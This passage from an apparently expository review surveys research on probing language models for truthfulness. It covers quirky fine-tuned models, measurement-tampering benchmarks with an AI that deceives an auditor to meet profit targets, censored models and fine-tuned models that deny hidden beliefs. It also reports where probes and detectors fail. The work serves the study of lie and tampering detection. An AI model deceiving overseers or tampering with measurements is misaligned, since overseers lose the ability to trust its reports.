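
For the best probe on hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a share of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79. The shares for single datasets are less reliable. On capital cities, for example, fine-tuning barely taught the models Bob's error, so the floor (0.89) is close to the ceiling (0.93), and the best probe's share is −1.03.

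Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured how far each layer's probe beat chance on the kind of prompt it was trained on, and chose the earliest layer whose margin was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule doesn't use Bob's prompts, so even someone who has never caught the model giving a false answer could apply it.

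In the last column, the unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, did much worse when their training data included Bob's prompts and hard questions, even though they can learn from unlabelled questions. This is probably because Bob's answers gave them another prominent feature to find. They were also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the phrasing of the prompts for Mistral 7B, the share for CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

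The supervised probes recovered much of what the model knew on questions harder than any in their training data, even though that data had no examples of the model answering wrongly. They recovered a larger share when the base model was more capable. But a probe's reading isn't always this stable, as Tran found with repeated answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

### How Bob differs from a human judge

The quirky models differ slightly from the design described at the start of this section. Alice's prompts include cities like New York and Sydney, with the correct labels, so the probe's training data already contradicts Bob's rule. The experiment can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's output, but not from one that tracks the opinion of a judge who agreed with every training label. A stricter version would leave out the training questions on which Alice and Bob differ.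 That is possible for cities but not for the five arithmetic datasets. Bob rejects every correct result there, so he and Alice agree only when both say "False", which leaves no positive examples.

Alice, whose answers serve as labels, is also never wrong, so a probe that reads "what Alice would say" gets a perfect score. In the human simulator problem, by contrast, the person who writes the labels makes mistakes.

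Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and testing them in Alice's prompts, where the model itself answered correctly. The probes tended to keep following Bob. The models evidently carried both the right and the wrong answer in a readable form, whichever they were about to give. A probe that reads a stored estimate of human opinion would need the model to carry a wrong answer in this way. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because Bob's rules are so simple that a model may represent what they depend on, such as a city's longitude, in any prompt without representing Bob at all.

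Human errors come from many misconceptions and gaps in the evidence rather than from one rule per subject, and people's beliefs agree with the truth far more often than Bob's do. The models learned about Bob from a brief round of fine-tuning in which a name in the prompt marked the error, whereas they learned about people from most of their pretraining text. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model could keep every persona's opinions, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston's, readable at all times. The beliefs of people in general seem more likely to stay readable.

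They also tried to detect that something was wrong without trying to recover the right answer. They fitted a statistical model to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new case was. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. The scores were much lower on the three datasets where the models' behaviour hardly differed between the two names, which suggests that the detector was not just responding to the word "Bob". But if a model always answered by imitating people, the questions people get wrong would not look unusual. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cover a model whose mechanism never tracks the truth and fails only on questions that nobody can supervise.

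### Sensors instead of a judge

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) kept closer to the strict design with a Python version of the diamond vault. The vault is a list containing a Diamond object, and a robber and a protector each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine and greatest hardness of any object in the vault, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. All three can pass even when the diamond is gone. In one example, the robber removes it, but a hard rock passes the hardness test, and earlier lines have rewritten the functions that report the shine and print the contents.

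The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% contain the diamond and pass every measurement, while 10% pass every measurement without it. The methods may use the untrusted programs and their measurements, but not the labels for whether the diamond is there.

Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements, then looked for a probe that ranked real diamonds above fake ones. Every test case passes all the measurements, so a probe that detected only whether the measurements passed would score about 0.5.

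The simplest probe is trained only on the trusted examples, where truth and measurement agree. It did badly on a second dataset, made of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive an auditor. Its AUROC there was well below 0.5, so it tended to rank successful deceptions above real profits. This result is important to weigh against those from the quirky models, because here the training labels really were consistent with both truth and the measurement.

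Other methods used the untrusted data. One trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements contradict each other, often a sign of botched tampering. It was the best method on the stories, though far from perfect. Another removed the direction that encodes the combined measurement, then trained a probe on the trusted examples using what remained. On the diamond programs, four such methods clearly beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of computer programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method beat the simplest baselines. The model was also worse at predicting the measurements there (an AUROC of 0.80 for passing every test, compared with 0.93 for the diamonds), so it may have had little information about which programs were wrong.

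Contradictory sensors are useful because they can reveal tampering that only partly succeeded. A common misconception produces no such contradiction, since the people who share it all give the same answer. Another weakness of the stories is that GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome, so the ground truth is one model's judgement of a fictional plan.

### What people used to believe

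Past errors offer a more natural kind of human opinion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black compared two kinds of statement that are false by modern standards. People of the period would have believed the first kind, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin in 1882, and rejected the second, which covers similar topics. The study used 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 historical figures and types.

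On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe separated the two kinds with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to that of a truth probe trained on simple facts, with a cosine of −0.003. Ying and colleagues showed that two probes with very different directions can still give similar scores, so the truth probe's scores are better evidence than the cosine. On average, it gave +0.41 to statements that were accepted then and are true now, −1.10 to the old errors, and −0.97 to the plainly false statements, so having once been widely believed did not raise a statement's score.

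This suggests that a model can store what people believe separately from what is true, and that a linear probe can read both equally easily. However, some of the 95.2% accuracy may come from wording, because a language model wrote the statements from different instructions, one asking for superseded theories and the other allowing invented historical events. A word-counting classifier trained on the same statements would show how much of the accuracy requires a language model's activations.

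The result suggests that the probe doesn't follow Victorian opinion, but nobody expected it to. Modern writers describe the aether as a mistake, so a model's training text includes the claim that it doesn't exist. The more worrying possibility is that the probe follows present-day informed opinion. That opinion agrees with the truth labels on every statement in the study, so the result can't rule this out.

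The same data would allow the strict experiment. Besides the old errors, Sturgeon and colleagues collected truths that people of the period would have rejected. We could train a probe only on statements that Darwin's contemporaries would have judged correctly, and test it on the ones they would have got wrong. Their judgments would then serve as the labels, as ours do for an ordinary truth probe. Since the prompt would make modern knowledge the default, we should also repeat the test with prompts written in the style of the period.

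### Errors that the developers trained in

Researchers planted the errors in the quirky models, whereas Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics for reasons unrelated to such experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly. Over ten attempts, the smaller model got 26% of the relevant facts right more often than it contradicted them. After fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated topics, that share rose to 73%. The fine-tuning could not have taught it those facts, so it must have known many of them already.

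The probe was trained on true statements unrelated to China, for example about blue whales, that came after an instruction to be either accurate or false. Casademunt and colleagues then compared the probe with asking a model whether the answers were accurate. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| The model judges its answer, presented as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
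| The model says whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The probe did better than chance on both models, which would be unlikely if it treated the official account as true. On the larger model, however, it flagged 43% of the truthful answers. Casademunt and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and part of its disadvantage may be because that threshold did not suit these answers.

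The best method that used only the censored model was to ask it to judge the answer as if another model had written it. The developers' training apparently suppressed the facts in the model's own answers but did not teach it to defend its false answers in every context. Questioning would work less well on a model that lied consistently, which is the case probes are meant for. Like the study of past beliefs, the experiment does not separate truth from human opinion. GPT-4.1 mini supplied the reference facts and another model checked them, so a probe for what well-informed people outside China accept would score as well as a probe for truth.

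### Checking that the model still knows

All these tests assume that the model knows the right answer while it gives the wrong one, but training can make that assumption false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measured how far false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the truth probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures moved the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs against a challenge 14% of the time. Fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, which is known to cause broad misbehaviour, moved denials of atrocities and similar falsehoods by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. If a probe classifies such a claim as true, it may be correct about what the model now believes.

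The probe may also be unreliable on the new material. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), truth probes classified as true many false facts that fine-tuning had implanted in a model. Their scores favoured the falsehoods strongly on multiple-choice questions and more moderately in chat transcripts. But the chat scores already favoured the same falsehoods before fine-tuning, so the probes may not have transferred as well to that format.

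Cooney and colleagues gave some of their fine-tuned models new tasks to check whether the models held the beliefs they denied. For example, models with a hidden belief about the user's gender had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb shows the speaker's gender. They acted on the belief in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with the other. These rates are reasonable evidence of belief, since a model can often complete the task without using the belief.

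Unlike the others, this design separates the model's belief from human judgement. A reader of the conversation has no evidence of the user's gender, so a detector cannot find the lie by working out what a reader would conclude. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls such falsehoods "introspective", as opposed to "contextual" ones, which the transcript alone reveals.

Accuracy dropped sharply on these and the other fine-tuned models partly because the probes' thresholds no longer fit. Median AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell, from 0.87 to 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe and from 0.91 to 0.75 for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Cooney and colleagues also tested models that received the secret in a system prompt instead of through fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure.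 The other probe was still near chance, which suggests that it could not detect this kind of lie at all.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage it would lose with a model that hid its reasons.

### Questions within human reach

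People with the right resources could answer the hard questions in these experiments. In the quirky datasets, a "hard" city has few inhabitants and a "hard" sum has large numbers, so an atlas or a calculator would be enough. A probe could score perfectly on hemispheres, the aether and Tiananmen Square by tracking what a well-informed person would say today. The persona tests of von Klinski and colleagues have the same limit.

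Researchers have to choose such questions because they need to know the answers to score a probe. The secret about the user's gender comes closest to being an exception, because an outsider could not guess what the model believes. But the researchers supplied that belief, so the model did not have to discover anything. None of the experiments includes a conclusion that a model reached by itself and that no person could check, which is the case where people most want a truthfulness probe.
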